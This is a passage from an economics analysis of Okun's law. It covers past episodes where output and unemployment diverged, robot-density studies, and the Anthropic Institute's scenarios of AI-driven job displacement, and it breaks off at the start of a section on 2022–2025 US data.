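Daly and Hobijn then compared participation, hours per worker and productivity with the way each usually moves when output falls. Participation dropped sharply in 2009, and hours per worker fell about as much as in earlier slumps, so neither could explain the extra unemployment. Output per hour could explain it, because it had risen far outside its earlier range. They suspected that some of the surge was temporary, because firms had laid off their least productive workers and the remaining staff were working harder. Firms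 may also have cut staff whose work GDP does not count, such as building up know-how inside the company, which would eliminate jobs without reducing measured output.

Much of the productivity surge turned out to be an error in the data. In the fourth quarter of 2008, unemployment was 2.1 percentage points higher than a year earlier. Figures published in March 2009 showed GDP per person falling less than 2 percent over that year, but by late 2013 the government had revised the fall to almost 4 percent. When the San Francisco Fed replotted the recession with the revised figures, the path looked much like the one after the 1973 recession, and productivity looked much more typical. Since unemployment lags output, the deeper fall in 2008 also accounts for some of the layoffs in 2009.

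The revisions came mainly from Census surveys and tax returns, which arrive long after the first GDP estimate. Later data made the 2001 episode look worse, but made those of the 1970s and 1990s look better. These delays are a practical problem for anyone watching for AI-driven automation, which could appear as a productivity surge with rising unemployment. The 2009 data seemed to show that pattern, and it took several years to find out that much of the surge was not real.

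### The pandemic

The pandemic produced the largest residual in the postwar data, and technology did not contribute to it. The economy lost 22 million jobs in two months, and GDP in the second quarter of 2020 was 10 percent smaller than two quarters earlier, according to Brookings (2022). With a slope of 0.40 and break-even growth of 3.3 percent a year, a fall of that size over half a year should raise the unemployment rate by about 4.7 percentage points. The quarterly average rate rose by 9.4 points, from 3.6 to 13.0 percent.

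Two features of the lockdowns explain most of the difference. Of the 23 million Americans unemployed in April 2020, about 18 million were on temporary layoff, so they counted as unemployed without having to look for work. Employers also cut the most jobs in restaurants, hotels and shops, which produce relatively little output per worker, so losing those jobs reduced GDP less than losing the same number of average jobs would have. For the same reason, measured output per hour jumped during the lockdowns, although nobody had become more efficient.

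Unemployment then fell much faster than forecasters expected. The Congressional Budget Office had forecast a rate of 10.1 percent at the end of 2021 (Fortune, 2021), but the actual rate was 3.9 percent. Most people on temporary layoff went back to their old employers, which people whose jobs had been automated would not be able to do.

### When output fell and jobs stayed

Germany had the opposite experience to the United States in 2009. Its GDP fell by more than 5 percent, more than American GDP did, but its unemployment rate barely changed. *Labor Markets in the Global Financial Crisis* (Daly, Fernald and colleagues, 2013) splits the response of 15 rich countries into employment, hours per worker and productivity. In Germany, hours and productivity fell much more than in earlier downturns, while employment hardly moved. This was partly because German policy made it easy for employers to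 shorten working hours, and the state replaced some of the lost pay under the short-time work scheme. More than a million workers were on the scheme at its peak in 2009.

European governments widely adopted job retention schemes during the pandemic. Euro area GDP fell by about 15 percent between late 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, yet the unemployment rate rose by only about 1.5 percentage points. Kiss, Turrini and van Herck (2024), in *The resilience of euro area labour markets to recent economic shocks*, credit these schemes with preserving valuable matches between workers and firms. Governments had scaled the schemes down by mid-2022.

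But the euro area's labor market then kept outperforming its output without the schemes. Employment usually grows at about half the rate of GDP, but from the end of 2021 to the middle of 2025 the two grew at almost the same rate, according to *The labour market in the euro area*, published by SUERF, a European network of economists and central bankers. When the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported on a study by the European Central Bank (ECB), the euro area economy had stagnated for a year and unemployment was at a record low of 6.3 percent. Unemployment was still close to its record low in March 2026, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Euro area wage growth to slow despite record low unemployment* (2026).

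In the euro area after the pandemic, employment grew faster than output, so output per worker fell. *Explaining the resilience of the euro area labour market*, an ECB study by Berson, Botelho and colleagues (2025), lists lower real wages, higher profit margins, shorter average hours and a growing labor force among the causes. Prices rose faster than wages in 2022, so each worker became cheaper relative to what the firm sold. Margins widened, and firms could afford to keep people through a weak period. *Drivers of employment growth in the euro area after the pandemic*, a separate ECB analysis by Consolo and Foroni (2024), also treats the fall in real wages as the key to the growth in jobs. The Bank of Finland Bulletin's *Will the euro area's robust employment growth continue?* adds that immigration had enlarged the workforce and that each worker was working fewer hours.

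The euro area's divergence lasted about three and a half years, longer than any of the American ones in which unemployment was too high. If AI had begun to displace European workers in that period, a much larger opposing force would have made the effect hard to detect.

### Did machines cause the jobless recoveries?

Jaimovich and Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, make the strongest case that automation was behind the American pattern. Job polarization is the shrinking share of employment in middle-skill occupations that consist mostly of routine tasks, such as clerical work and machine operation. Jaimovich and Siu found that essentially all the loss of routine jobs happens in economic downturns, although polarization is usually thought of as a slow trend. They also found that these occupations account for the jobless recoveries, since routine jobs are the ones that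 fail to come back. A laid-off bookkeeper who would once have waited for a recall has to change occupation instead, which takes time.

*The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2015) provides similar evidence. It groups American occupations by how their employment moved over the business cycle from 1976 to 2013, without deciding in advance which ones are routine. The two resulting groups correspond roughly to routine and non-routine jobs, and the cyclical pattern of employment in both changed around 1990. Without that change, employment would have recovered significantly more strongly after each of the three recessions.

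If technology was the cause, though, other rich countries should have had jobless recoveries too, because they bought the same technology and lost the same kinds of jobs. Graetz and Michaels tested this on 71 recessions in 17 countries from 1970 to 2011. They compared growth in hours worked and GDP in a recession year and each of the next two years with growth in years of expansion, and checked whether the difference changed after 1985. They then did the same for 28 industries to see whether those with more routine work had recovered more slowly.

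Across the 17 countries, recoveries after 1985 were weaker in output but not clearly weaker in jobs. In the first year after a recession, GDP growth was 1.1 percentage points lower than in earlier recoveries. Growth in hours was only 0.3 percentage points lower, with a standard error of 0.6. Job growth was no slower in routine-intensive industries, or in industries where robots could do more of the work, than in others. Industries that used more information technology had somewhat slower job growth in the first year, but not in the second.

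The United States differs from the other countries. In the first year of recoveries after 1985, hours in a US industry one standard deviation more routine than average grew about 2 points less than in earlier recoveries, which matches Jaimovich and Siu's findings. But Graetz and Michaels did not find the same effect among middle-skill workers in routine US industries.

The cross-country evidence is weaker than its sample size suggests. The standard error is 0.6, so hours may have grown a full point more slowly in recent recoveries. The industry data are annual, so when a recession ends mid-year, that year's figures combine recession and recovery. The American results rest on three recessions. Still, the comparison contradicts the simplest version of the claim, that information technology makes recoveries jobless wherever firms adopt it. Part of the explanation must be specific to the United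 States. Graetz and Michaels mention longer unemployment benefits, the decline of unions and differences in how American firms use technology, but do not choose among them.

### Keeping idle staff and letting them go

Productivity in the United States behaves unusually in a slump. Okun's textbook ratio, a one-point rise in unemployment for every 3 percent of output lost, depends on labor hoarding, which means keeping idle staff when sales fall.

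If firms stop hoarding labor and productivity no longer falls when output does, employment, hours and participation must absorb the whole 3 percent fall in output, including the 1 percent that productivity used to absorb. If they share it in the same proportions as before, unemployment rises by 1.5 points instead of 1, and the Okun coefficient goes from about −0.33 to −0.5. This can happen without any change in technology if managers become quicker to lay people off.

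Daly and colleagues found a similar change in most rich countries. Around 1980, each extra percentage point of unemployment went with nearly 3 points less output growth in the average country. By the early 2000s the figure was close to 1. They point to weaker unions, looser employment protection and more flexible labor markets as reasons for the decline. After 2007 the figure returned to the levels of the 1980s, because some countries protected jobs and others did not. Higher unemployment went with rising productivity in the United States but falling productivity in France.

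Labor hoarding can also make a recovery look jobless. A German factory that kept its staff on reduced hours in 2009 could meet returning orders in 2010 by restoring those hours, without hiring. Output grew faster than employment because the factory had not cut jobs during the recession. A forecaster who looks only at the recovery could mistake this for automation, so the comparison has to include the preceding recession.

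### Robots and the Okun coefficient

A direct test of automation on Okun's law appeared in the *International Labour Review*, where Brzozowski and Siwińska-Gorzelak (2025), in *Exploring the impact of automation on employment during expansions and contractions*, used annual data for 35 OECD countries from 1996 to 2020. They measured automation as the number of industrial robots per 1,000 people employed in 1995. The average was about 1.2, and country averages ran from 0.005 in Colombia to 6.8 in South Korea. Their main equation adds robots to the gap form:

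$$u_{it} - u^*_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_1\,\text{gap}_{it} + \beta_2\,\text{robots}_{it} + \beta_3\,(\text{robots}_{it} \times \text{gap}_{it}) + e_{it}$$

Here the gap is actual output minus potential output, so it is negative in a slump, and $\alpha_i$ is a constant for each country. The coefficient of interest, $\beta_3$, measures how much each additional robot per 1,000 workers changes the response of unemployment to output. Firms may buy robots because workers are scarce, which would confuse cause and effect. The two economists therefore used only the part of robot density predicted by other variables, such as the mix of industries and occupations in 1995 and the share of older people. They ran the equation separately for years with output below potential, which they call contractions, and years with output at or above potential, or expansions.

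The table gives their results from the standard version of this method, converted to the percentage-point effect of 1 percent more output on unemployment. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Sample | Form of the law | Effect with no robots | Change for each robot per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions | gap | −0.56 (0.09) | +0.21 (0.06) |
| Contractions | difference | −0.44 (0.04) | +0.09 (0.03) |
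| Expansions | gap | −0.25 (0.03) | −0.05 (0.05) |
| Expansions | difference | −0.21 (0.03) | −0.08 (0.05) |

In contractions, unemployment rose less where robot density was higher. A 1 percent shortfall in output raised unemployment by about 0.32 percentage points at the average robot density, compared with 0.56 with no robots. In expansions, robots made no significant difference. Using employment instead of unemployment gave the same pattern. Brzozowski and Siwińska-Gorzelak conclude that automation preserves jobs in recessions and does not cause jobless recoveries. They suggest that firms with robots employ more skilled people, whom they are reluctant to lose, and come through recessions in better financial shape.

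The study's design does not support its conclusion about recoveries. A jobless recovery happens while output is still below potential but rising, and the study counts those years as contractions. A weak link between output and unemployment in the contraction sample means that unemployment rises less when output falls, but also falls less when output recovers. The expansion sample mostly starts after the jobless phase is over.

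The size of the effect is also hard to accept. In the gap form, unemployment stops responding to output at 2.7 robots per 1,000 workers. At South Korea's average density, the formula implies that unemployment falls when output drops below potential. The difference form gives the same odd result for South Korea, though smaller. The linear interaction probably extrapolates a modest effect too far.

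Another possible explanation is that Germany, Japan and South Korea, which have many robots, also have a tradition of keeping staff through slumps. The result holds when the study controls for strict dismissal rules, but those rules are not the same as short-time work or company custom. The instruments don't rule out this explanation either, because a country with a large car industry in 1995 may also differ from others in its labor relations. The robots studied weld and lift in factories, so the estimates provide little evidence about software that does office work.

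### How often the law failed, and for how long

The annual difference form lets us compare the American episodes directly. The table applies Ball, Leigh and Loungani's line, $\Delta u = 1.32 - 0.40\,g$, to official annual averages for growth and unemployment. In their data, the line's typical annual error was 0.59 percentage point.

| Year | Output growth (%) | Predicted change in unemployment | Actual change | Okun residual |
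|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 3.5 | −0.1 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| 1993 | 2.8 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| 2002 | 1.7 | +0.6 | +1.1 | +0.5 |
| 2009 | −2.6 | +2.4 | +3.5 | +1.1 |
| 2011 | 1.6 | +0.7 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| 2014 | 2.5 | +0.3 | −1.2 | −1.5 |
| 2020 | −2.1 | +2.2 | +4.4 | +2.2 |
| 2021 | 6.1 | −1.1 | −2.8 | −1.7 |

The large positive residuals since 1990, which resemble what AI might cause, came in 1992, 2009 and 2020, all during or just after a recession. Each lasted one year, and most or all of the excess disappeared in 1993 and 2021. Years in which output grows fast and unemployment rises are rarer still. From 1949 to 2019, output grew by more than the break-even rate of 3.3 percent in 33 calendar years, and unemployment fell in all but two of them, 1963 and 1992. In 1971, growth was almost exactly at the break-even rate and unemployment rose by a point. A year of fast growth with rising unemployment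 would therefore be unusual, but it has happened at least twice without AI, and unemployment fell the following year both times.

From 2011 to 2018 the line missed in the opposite direction, and unemployment did better than predicted every year, by at least 0.6 point. Because participation was falling and the labor force and productivity were growing slowly, the economy needed much less than 3.3 percent growth to bring unemployment down. The old line can therefore mislead a forecaster. If AI had added 0.6 point to unemployment in 2017, the residual would have moved from about −0.8 to −0.2, and the year would have looked more normal than it was.

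Earlier automation had only a faint effect on this record. Computer investment in the 1990s added at most a quarter of a point a year to the residual, and industrial robots seem to have changed, if anything, how unemployment responds in slumps. The best evidence of an effect comes from American recessions after 1990, when the loss of routine jobs delayed the return of employment by a year or more. It did not keep unemployment high permanently, as the rate was back at 4.0 percent in 2000 and at 3.7 percent in 2019.

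## What would AI-driven automation do to the relationship?

Computers and industrial robots barely changed the link between output and unemployment. AI could automate more kinds of work in less time, and its effect on the link would depend on what happens to the people whose tasks it takes over. They might keep their jobs and produce more, look for new jobs, stop looking for work, or accept lower pay.

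### Four channels and the terms they move

The intercept of the difference form, $b(n+\lambda)$, depends on labor force growth, $n$, and trend productivity growth, $\lambda$, and assumes that normal unemployment, $u^*$, stays constant. AI could change $u^*$, so it needs a term of its own:

$$\Delta u_t = b\,(n+\lambda) - b\,g_t + \Delta u^*_t + e_t$$

| What happens to the affected workers | Term that moves | Employment | Unemployment |
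|---|---|---|---|
| They produce more in the same jobs | $\lambda$ rises | steady if output keeps pace | steady if output keeps pace |
| They search for new jobs | $u^*$ rises | falls | rises |
| They leave the labor force | $n$ falls | falls | steady |
| They work for lower wages | none | steady | steady |

If a forecaster keeps the old intercept, faster productivity growth produces a positive residual only while the faster growth continues. For example, if AI raises productivity growth by 2 points a year for five years and growth then returns to normal, a slope of 0.27 gives a residual of about half a point in each of those years. The residual is zero afterward, even though firms still use all the AI they adopted.

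Displaced workers raise unemployment at any given level of output while they search for new jobs. The number searching equals the number displaced each month times the average length of a search in months. If AI displaces 1 percent of the labor force a year and each displaced worker searches for eight months, unemployment is two-thirds of a percentage point higher than it would otherwise be, and it stays higher by that amount as long as displacement continues at the same pace. But the difference form uses changes in unemployment, so displacement produces a positive residual only while the number of searchers is growing. Steady displacement would therefore produce positive residuals only at first. They would continue only if displacement accelerated or searches lengthened.

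When people stop looking for work, labor force growth $n$ falls, which offsets the effect of faster productivity growth on break-even growth. Suppose productivity growth rises from 1.5 to 2.5 percent a year while labor force growth falls from 0.5 to −0.5 percent. Break-even growth is 2 percent in both cases. An economy growing at 2 percent would lose half a percent of its jobs every year with no change in unemployment and no Okun residual.

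Wages do not appear in the equation. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) separates two effects of automation on pay. Lower costs expand output and raise demand for labor, while machines that take over tasks reduce that demand. In the paper's model, output per worker rises whichever effect is stronger, but wages rise only if AI complements labor enough. If AI is a perfect substitute for workers, wages fall. If they fall far enough, employers can find it worthwhile to keep everyone, so employment and unemployment need not change.

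These channels can operate together. A call center that adopts AI might keep some agents at lower pay and lay off others. Some of those laid off might look for work while the rest retire, and only those who look for work raise the unemployment rate.

### Fewer hours for the same sales

If AI lets a firm fill its orders with 5 percent fewer hours and its customers buy no more than before, the firm also needs less labor in the short run, until it cuts prices or demand grows. In terms of Okun's law, output growth has not yet reached the new break-even rate.

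Galí (1999), in *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle*, looked for this effect in data for the United States and the other G7 countries. He assumed that only technology changes output per hour permanently, so any productivity gain from a spending boom, for example, would fade. This assumption let him separate the effects of technology on productivity and hours from the effects of everything else, using a vector autoregression, which predicts each variable from recent values of all of them. Hours worked fell persistently after technology improved. Employment fell in every G7 country except Japan.

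Galí and Rabanal (2005), in *Technology Shocks and Aggregate Fluctuations*, repeated the American estimate with data through 2002. Hours took more than a year to return to about their old level. Technology accounted for only 5 percent of the business-cycle variation in hours and 7 percent of the variation in output. They also describe a 1995 study by Blanchard, Solow and Wilson in which a productivity gain raised unemployment for about three quarters, and unemployment then soon returned to its original level.

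Christiano, Eichenbaum and Vigfusson (2003), in *What Happens After a Technology Shock?*, made the same assumption about technology and got the opposite result. They traced the disagreement to whether the equations use the level or the growth rate of hours per person. When they used the level in data for 1948–2001, a typical technology improvement raised output by 1.17 percent and hours by 0.34 percent in the same quarter. When they used the growth rate, output rose by 0.56 percent and hours fell by 0.31 percent.

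The choice between levels and growth rates matters because hours per person drift slowly over decades. Using growth rates distorts the estimates if hours always return to a fixed average, and using levels makes the estimates unreliable if they don't. Standard statistical tests could not settle which is true, so Christiano and his coauthors simulated both cases. In 1,000 artificial data sets from their levels model, in which technology raises hours, an analyst using growth rates would, on average, wrongly find a fall in hours about as large as the one in the real data. In data simulated from the growth-rate model, in which technology lowers hours, an analyst using levels would usually find a fall too, but the estimates varied so widely that a rise could appear by chance. From these simulations, they put the odds at about 2 to 1 in favor of levels. Adding a test of how well past hours predict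 later changes made the odds in favor of levels overwhelming.

Galí and Rabanal objected that these odds assume both versions are equally likely at the start, although American hours per person do not appear to fluctuate around a constant when plotted. When they removed a curved trend from hours per person, hours fell after a technology improvement. Hours also fell when they used total hours instead, whether in levels, in growth rates or with the trend removed. Even their own levels estimate for hours per person showed only a tiny rise, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

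Later checks mostly support Galí. The economist Karl Whelan found that Galí's result holds up under changes to the data definitions or the number of lags, but the levels result does not. *Measures of Per Capita Hours and Their Implications for the Technology-Hours Debate* adjusts hours for government employment, schooling and an aging population, which account for some of the slow drift. With that adjustment, both methods show hours falling in the short run.

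A short-lived fall in hours therefore seems more likely than a rise, but there is little evidence of a lasting fall. The levels model assumes there is no permanent effect. The growth-rate model allows one, and Christiano and his coauthors use it to estimate a long-run gain in hours of 0.06 percent. On this evidence, a single burst of AI adoption would disturb Okun's law for a few quarters. If productivity gains grew larger each year, demand might keep falling behind, but the postwar data contain no such run of gains.

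### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* combines several of these channels in one model. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026. The model starts from an economy without AI that grows 2 percent a year with 3.8 percent unemployment.

In the model, production consists of tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and each task is performed many times. Each time, firms use a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. When AI makes a task cheaper, firms use more of it, but its use rises proportionally less than its price falls. The elasticity of substitution is 0.5, so a 10 percent fall in a task's relative price increases its use by about 5 percent.

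Adoption then depends on how many tasks AI can affect and how often firms use it for those tasks. In the modest scenario, AI performs or assists with 4 percent of the economy's work in 2030 and cuts the cost of that work by about 26 percent. In the substantial scenario, it performs or assists with 12 percent and cuts the cost by about 36 percent. In the extreme scenario, the figures are 30 percent and about 55 percent.

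Korinek and colleagues distinguish automation, in which AI does the work alone, from augmentation, in which a worker uses AI to work faster. Automation makes up half of AI use in their modest scenario, three quarters in the substantial one and nine tenths in the extreme one. For every four tasks that AI automates, it creates two new tasks for people in the modest scenario, one in the substantial scenario and none in the extreme scenario.

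Augmentation can reduce the need for labor too. In the substantial scenario, a lawyer with AI needs 36 percent less time for each contract. Clients order more reviews because they are cheaper, but not enough to fill the time saved, so total hours on that work fall by about 20 percent. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), making workers more efficient can reduce employment whenever firms have little room to expand output.

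In the model, displaced workers can move to other jobs because AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 percent of American workers. Demand for builders, nurses and electricians grows as the rest of the economy gets richer. In the substantial scenario, the model implies that noncognitive occupations would need about 8 percent more workers by 2030 than in 2024, and cognitive occupations nearly 5 percent fewer.

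Two frictions turn this shift into unemployment. First, cognitive wages adjust slowly. Each year they close half of the gap to the level at which employers would keep everyone, and firms lay people off until the gap closes. Second, laid-off workers have trouble changing occupations. Searching for a job in the other group of occupations is normally 17 percent as effective as searching in one's own, and Korinek and colleagues assume that this drops to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one. Unemployment rises by the number of people that cognitive occupations release minus the number that other occupations absorb.

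The table gives the state of the economy at the start of 2030. Employment is relative to mid-2026.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, percent above the path without AI | 0 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| GDP growth over the past year, percent | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Unemployment, all workers, percent | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers, percent | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
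| Change in cognitive employment, percent | 0 | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |
| Cognitive wage, percent above the path without AI | 0 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Other wages, percent above the path without AI | 0 | 1.1 | 5.9 | 33.6 |

In the substantial scenario described in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the paper, about 2.5 percent of all workers are displaced from knowledge work by 2030. Of all workers, 1.8 percent have found jobs in other occupations by then and 0.7 percent are still looking. In normal times, about 0.9 percent of employed people become unemployed every month, so the added displacement over several years is smaller than the normal flow into unemployment in one quarter.

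The extreme scenario differs mainly in how hard it is to find other work. Cognitive employment falls by an amount equal to about 13 percent of the labor force in three and a half years. That averages less than 4 percent a year, about a third of the ordinary flow into unemployment. Unemployment still triples, because most people who lose cognitive work have not found a job elsewhere by 2030. The size of this increase is sensitive to the assumptions about job search, and little evidence supports any particular value for them. In past data, unemployed sales and office workers took jobs outside cognitive work 28 percent of the time, compared with only 10 percent for managers and professionals.

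### Okun's law applied to the scenarios

A forecaster who did not know about AI would expect the extra output to bring unemployment down. Textbooks usually assume that each extra percent of output lowers unemployment by half a point. In the substantial scenario, output is 8.3 percent above its old path, so the forecaster would expect unemployment to fall by 4.2 points, to below zero. In the model it rises by 0.8 point, which leaves a residual of 5 points between the model and the forecast.

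Most of this gap comes from using the wrong potential output. Korinek and colleagues do not print potential output for an economy with AI, but their equations determine it. If workers could move freely between occupations and unemployment stayed at 3.8 percent, output in 2030 would be about 1.7, 9.1 and 44 percent above the path without AI. Measured against this higher potential, output falls short in all three scenarios, so Okun's law predicts higher unemployment. In the substantial scenario,

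$$G = 100 \times \frac{109.1 - 108.3}{109.1} \approx 0.7, \qquad 0.5 \times 0.7 \approx 0.4$$

The predicted rise is 0.4 percentage point. All changes in the next table are percentage-point differences from the normal unemployment rate of 3.8 percent.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change predicted with the old potential | −0.8 | −4.2 | −16.2 |
| Change in the model | +0.1 | +0.8 | +8.1 |
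| Residual with the old potential | +0.9 | +5.0 | +24.3 |
| Change predicted with the higher potential | about 0 | +0.4 | +4.0 |
| Residual with the higher potential | +0.1 | +0.4 | +4.1 |

In the substantial scenario, more than nine tenths of the residual disappears once potential output includes AI. The remaining 0.4 point comes mostly from the difficulty of changing occupations. Nobody could confidently make this correction in real time, because it requires knowing how much AI has added to potential output.

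These residuals build up over several years, and almost all of the difference between the scenarios arises after 2027. In the year before 2030, growth in the substantial scenario is 3.4 points above its old break-even rate, so the old line predicts that unemployment will fall by 1.7 points. Because unemployment rises in the model instead, the residual for that year is more than 1.7 points, about three times the old line's typical annual error of 0.6 point. The modest scenario adds only 0.4 point to growth, and its residual of 0.2 to 0.3 point would be too small to distinguish from that error.

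The linear rule fails in the extreme scenario. With the old potential, it predicts that unemployment will fall by 16 points from a starting rate of 3.8 percent, which is impossible. With the higher potential, it predicts a rise, but only about half the actual one. Economists estimated the slope from business cycles, in which output usually differs from its potential by only a few percent. In an ordinary slump, participation and hours per worker also fall, which limits the rise in unemployment. They don't change in this model, so output 8 percent below potential raises unemployment by about 8 points, twice what a slope of one half predicts.

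### Lower wages instead of unemployment

Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario, varying how quickly wages for cognitive work adjust. AI's abilities and use are the same in every row, and the table shows GDP and wages relative to the path without AI.

| Time for wages to close half of the gap | GDP, percent | Cognitive wage, percent | Unemployment, all workers, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
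| None (fully flexible) | +36.6 | −42.2 | 3.1 |
| 1 year | +32.4 | −11.5 | 11.9 |
| 2.4 years | +30.5 | −2.9 | 13.9 |
| About 7 years | +29.2 | +2.8 | 15.2 |

The same technology can therefore lead to unemployment of anywhere from 3 to 15 percent. With fully flexible wages, nearly all cognitive workers keep their jobs but earn 42 percent less than they would without AI. Unemployment falls slightly below normal, partly because other occupations are short of workers and pay 70 percent more than they would without AI.

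The evidence on how quickly wages adjust is mixed. Employers usually reset base pay once a year and rarely cut it, which suggests the slowest speed in the table. But the pay of new hires follows productivity closely, and displaced workers who find new jobs typically earn 10 to 20 percent less than before. Korinek and colleagues chose the one-year speed for all three scenarios, reasoning that a large, visible and permanent shock would make pay cuts more acceptable, as the crises of 2009 and 2020 did. If wages instead stay as rigid as they normally are for people who keep their jobs, unemployment would be about three percentage points higher in the extreme scenario.

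The Okun residual is a poor way to tell these outcomes apart. In the flexible-wage case, the old rule predicts that unemployment will fall by 18.3 points, but it falls by only 0.7, leaving a residual of 17.6 points. In the one-year case, the residual is 24.3 points. A forecaster using the old trend would see a very large break in both, although the first economy has almost full employment with far lower office pay and the second has one worker in eight unemployed.

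Correcting potential output does not fully solve this problem. With flexible wages, GDP is still about 5 percent below what the economy could produce if workers were in the right occupations. Under Okun's law, a shortfall that large should raise unemployment by 2.6 points, but unemployment is below normal. The residual is now negative because the lost output comes from people staying in poorly paid cognitive jobs rather than from idle workers.

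Some research suggests that automation could affect workers substantially by lowering wages, even without layoffs. Korinek and colleagues cite a model by Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026) in which technology that standardizes tasks lowers wages without lowering employment. They also cite a model by Autor and Thompson in which the wage for the remaining job rises if AI automates the tasks that need little expertise and falls if it automates the expert tasks.

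### What the scenarios leave out

The model's most important omission is weak demand. It has no sticky prices, so firms can always sell what the economy is able to produce. This leaves out the short-run channel that Galí studied and the possibility that displaced workers spend less and cause further layoffs. If spending were 2 percent below potential output, a slope of one half would add 1 point to unemployment, more than the 0.8 point from displacement in the substantial scenario.

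The risk is greatest in the extreme scenario. GDP is 32 percent higher than without AI, but total labor income is only 0.5 percent higher, so almost all the extra income goes to owners of capital. If they spend a smaller share of it than workers would have, and investment does not make up the difference, output will be lower than in the scenario. In slides published by the Bank of England, Korinek calls monetary policy a "blunt instrument" against a demand shortfall concentrated in the disrupted sectors and recommends fiscal policy instead.

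The model leaves out other sources of demand that would push unemployment down. Several economists who reviewed it asked Anthropic to make clearer that it excludes the extra demand from building data centers. That construction could hold unemployment down just as AI begins to displace office workers. The model also has no recessions or government responses, and a normal recession would easily hide the substantial scenario's effect. In 2009 alone, average unemployment rose by 3.5 percentage points.

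Nobody in the model leaves the labor force because of AI, although Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that past shifts between occupations ran largely through people entering and leaving it. In the extreme scenario, if everyone whom AI had added to the unemployed stopped looking, the rate would be 4.1 percent instead of 11.9:

$$\frac{3.8}{100 - 8.1} \approx 4.1\%$$

Output and the number of jobs would be the same as before. In the substantial scenario, the unemployment rate would return to 3.8 percent and so would not show the change. The scenarios are therefore best read as an upper estimate of how much displacement appears as unemployment, though weak demand could push the total higher.

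The model also assumes that AI does not speed up robotics before 2030. Some reviewers doubted its central assumption that exposed occupations will shrink at all, since cheaper services could increase demand enough for those occupations to grow.

### Which kinds of AI would raise unemployment

AI raises unemployment the most when it automates part of the economy's work quickly, pay is slow to fall, and the remaining jobs are hard for displaced workers to enter. The extreme scenario combines all of these conditions. Speed matters because normal turnover can absorb a slow decline. If an occupation needs 2 percent fewer people each year, employers can usually make the reduction by not replacing those who quit or retire. Few people are then laid off, although new graduates may find it harder to get hired.

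AI that mainly helps people work faster is less likely to raise unemployment, but other factors can offset this advantage. Korinek and colleagues ran the model using 3,259 American adults' expectations about AI. The median respondent expected about half of AI use to be automation, compared with three quarters in the substantial scenario. Yet the median outcomes were almost the same as in that scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher and unemployment at 4.6 percent. Respondents expected AI to be able to do more of the economy's work than the scenario assumes, and displaced workers to take longer to find new jobs, which offset the benefit of less automation.

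If AI and robots could do almost every job at a lower cost than people, displaced workers would have few occupations left to enter. The Anthropic Institute's model does not cover this scenario. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* notes that labor's share of income would collapse only in this case. Wages might fall close to the cost of the machines, and many people would have little reason to look for work. The unemployment rate would depend largely on whether they kept looking. People would still count as unemployed if their benefits required them to apply for jobs, but an unconditional income would let them stop looking and leave the count. Two countries with the same technology and number of jobs could therefore report very different unemployment rates.

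## Has the relationship broken since 2022?

In the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, almost all of the break in Okun's law comes after 2027, but American output and jobs had begun to diverge well before then. From 2022 to 2025, output grew at a solid pace while hiring slowed and unemployment crept up, which looked like the start of an unemployment divergence. In 2026, growth picked up and unemployment fell, but total hours worked hardly rose.

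### Growth without hiring, 2022 to 2025

Real GDP grew by 2.9 percent in 2023, 2.8 percent in 2024 and about 2.1 percent in 2025. Unemployment rose anyway, from 3.4 percent in April 2023, its lowest level since 1969, to 4.5 percent in November 2025 and 4.4 percent in December.

Job growth in 2025 slowed much more than the first figures suggested. The January edition of *The Employment Situation* (2026), the monthly jobs report of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), put payroll growth in 2025 at 584,000 jobs, compared with 2.0 million in 2024. In February BLS cut the 2025 figure to 181,000. The monthly survey covers only a sample of employers, so once a year BLS resets the totals to match nearly complete counts from unemployment insurance tax records. This time the reset lowered the March 2025 total by 898,000 jobs, or more than half a percent, compared with an average revision of 0.2 percent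 over the previous ten years. The December 2024 total also came down by 626,000, so a good part of the growth reported for 2024 had not happened either.

Health care added about 33,000 jobs a month in 2025, or 400,000 over the year, more than the economy's total net job gain. The federal government lost roughly 280,000 jobs, many through a resignation program. Payrolls in the rest of the economy were about flat.

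In February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Unprecedented ‘Jobless Boom’ Tests Limits of US GDP Expansion* compared the situation to the jobless recovery of the early 2000s, except that no recession had come first. Forecasters at the time expected 2.7 percent GDP growth for 2025, so the boom turned out smaller than the headline implied.

Whether unemployment rose more than Okun's law predicts depends almost entirely on break-even growth. The table uses a slope of 0.40 throughout and compares two break-even rates: the postwar 3.3 percent that Ball, Leigh and Loungani estimated, and the 2 percent growth that the Anthropic Institute's model assumes without AI. Changes and residuals are in percentage points.

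| Year | GDP growth (%) | Change in average unemployment | Residual, break-even 3.3% | Residual, break-even 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.9 | 0.0 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| 2024 | 2.8 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| 2025 | 2.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Total | 7.8 | +0.7 | −0.1 | +1.4 |

If the break-even growth rate is the postwar one, output grew too slowly in all three years to keep unemployment down, and Okun's law predicts the rise. If the rate is 2 percent, output grew faster than that every year and unemployment never fell, which meets the definition of an unemployment divergence. The lower rate is more realistic, given the postwar line's errors in the 2010s. But a total error of 1.4 points is not extraordinary, because annual errors of 0.6 point that persist a little typically add up to about 1.2 points over three years.

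### Waller's dilemma

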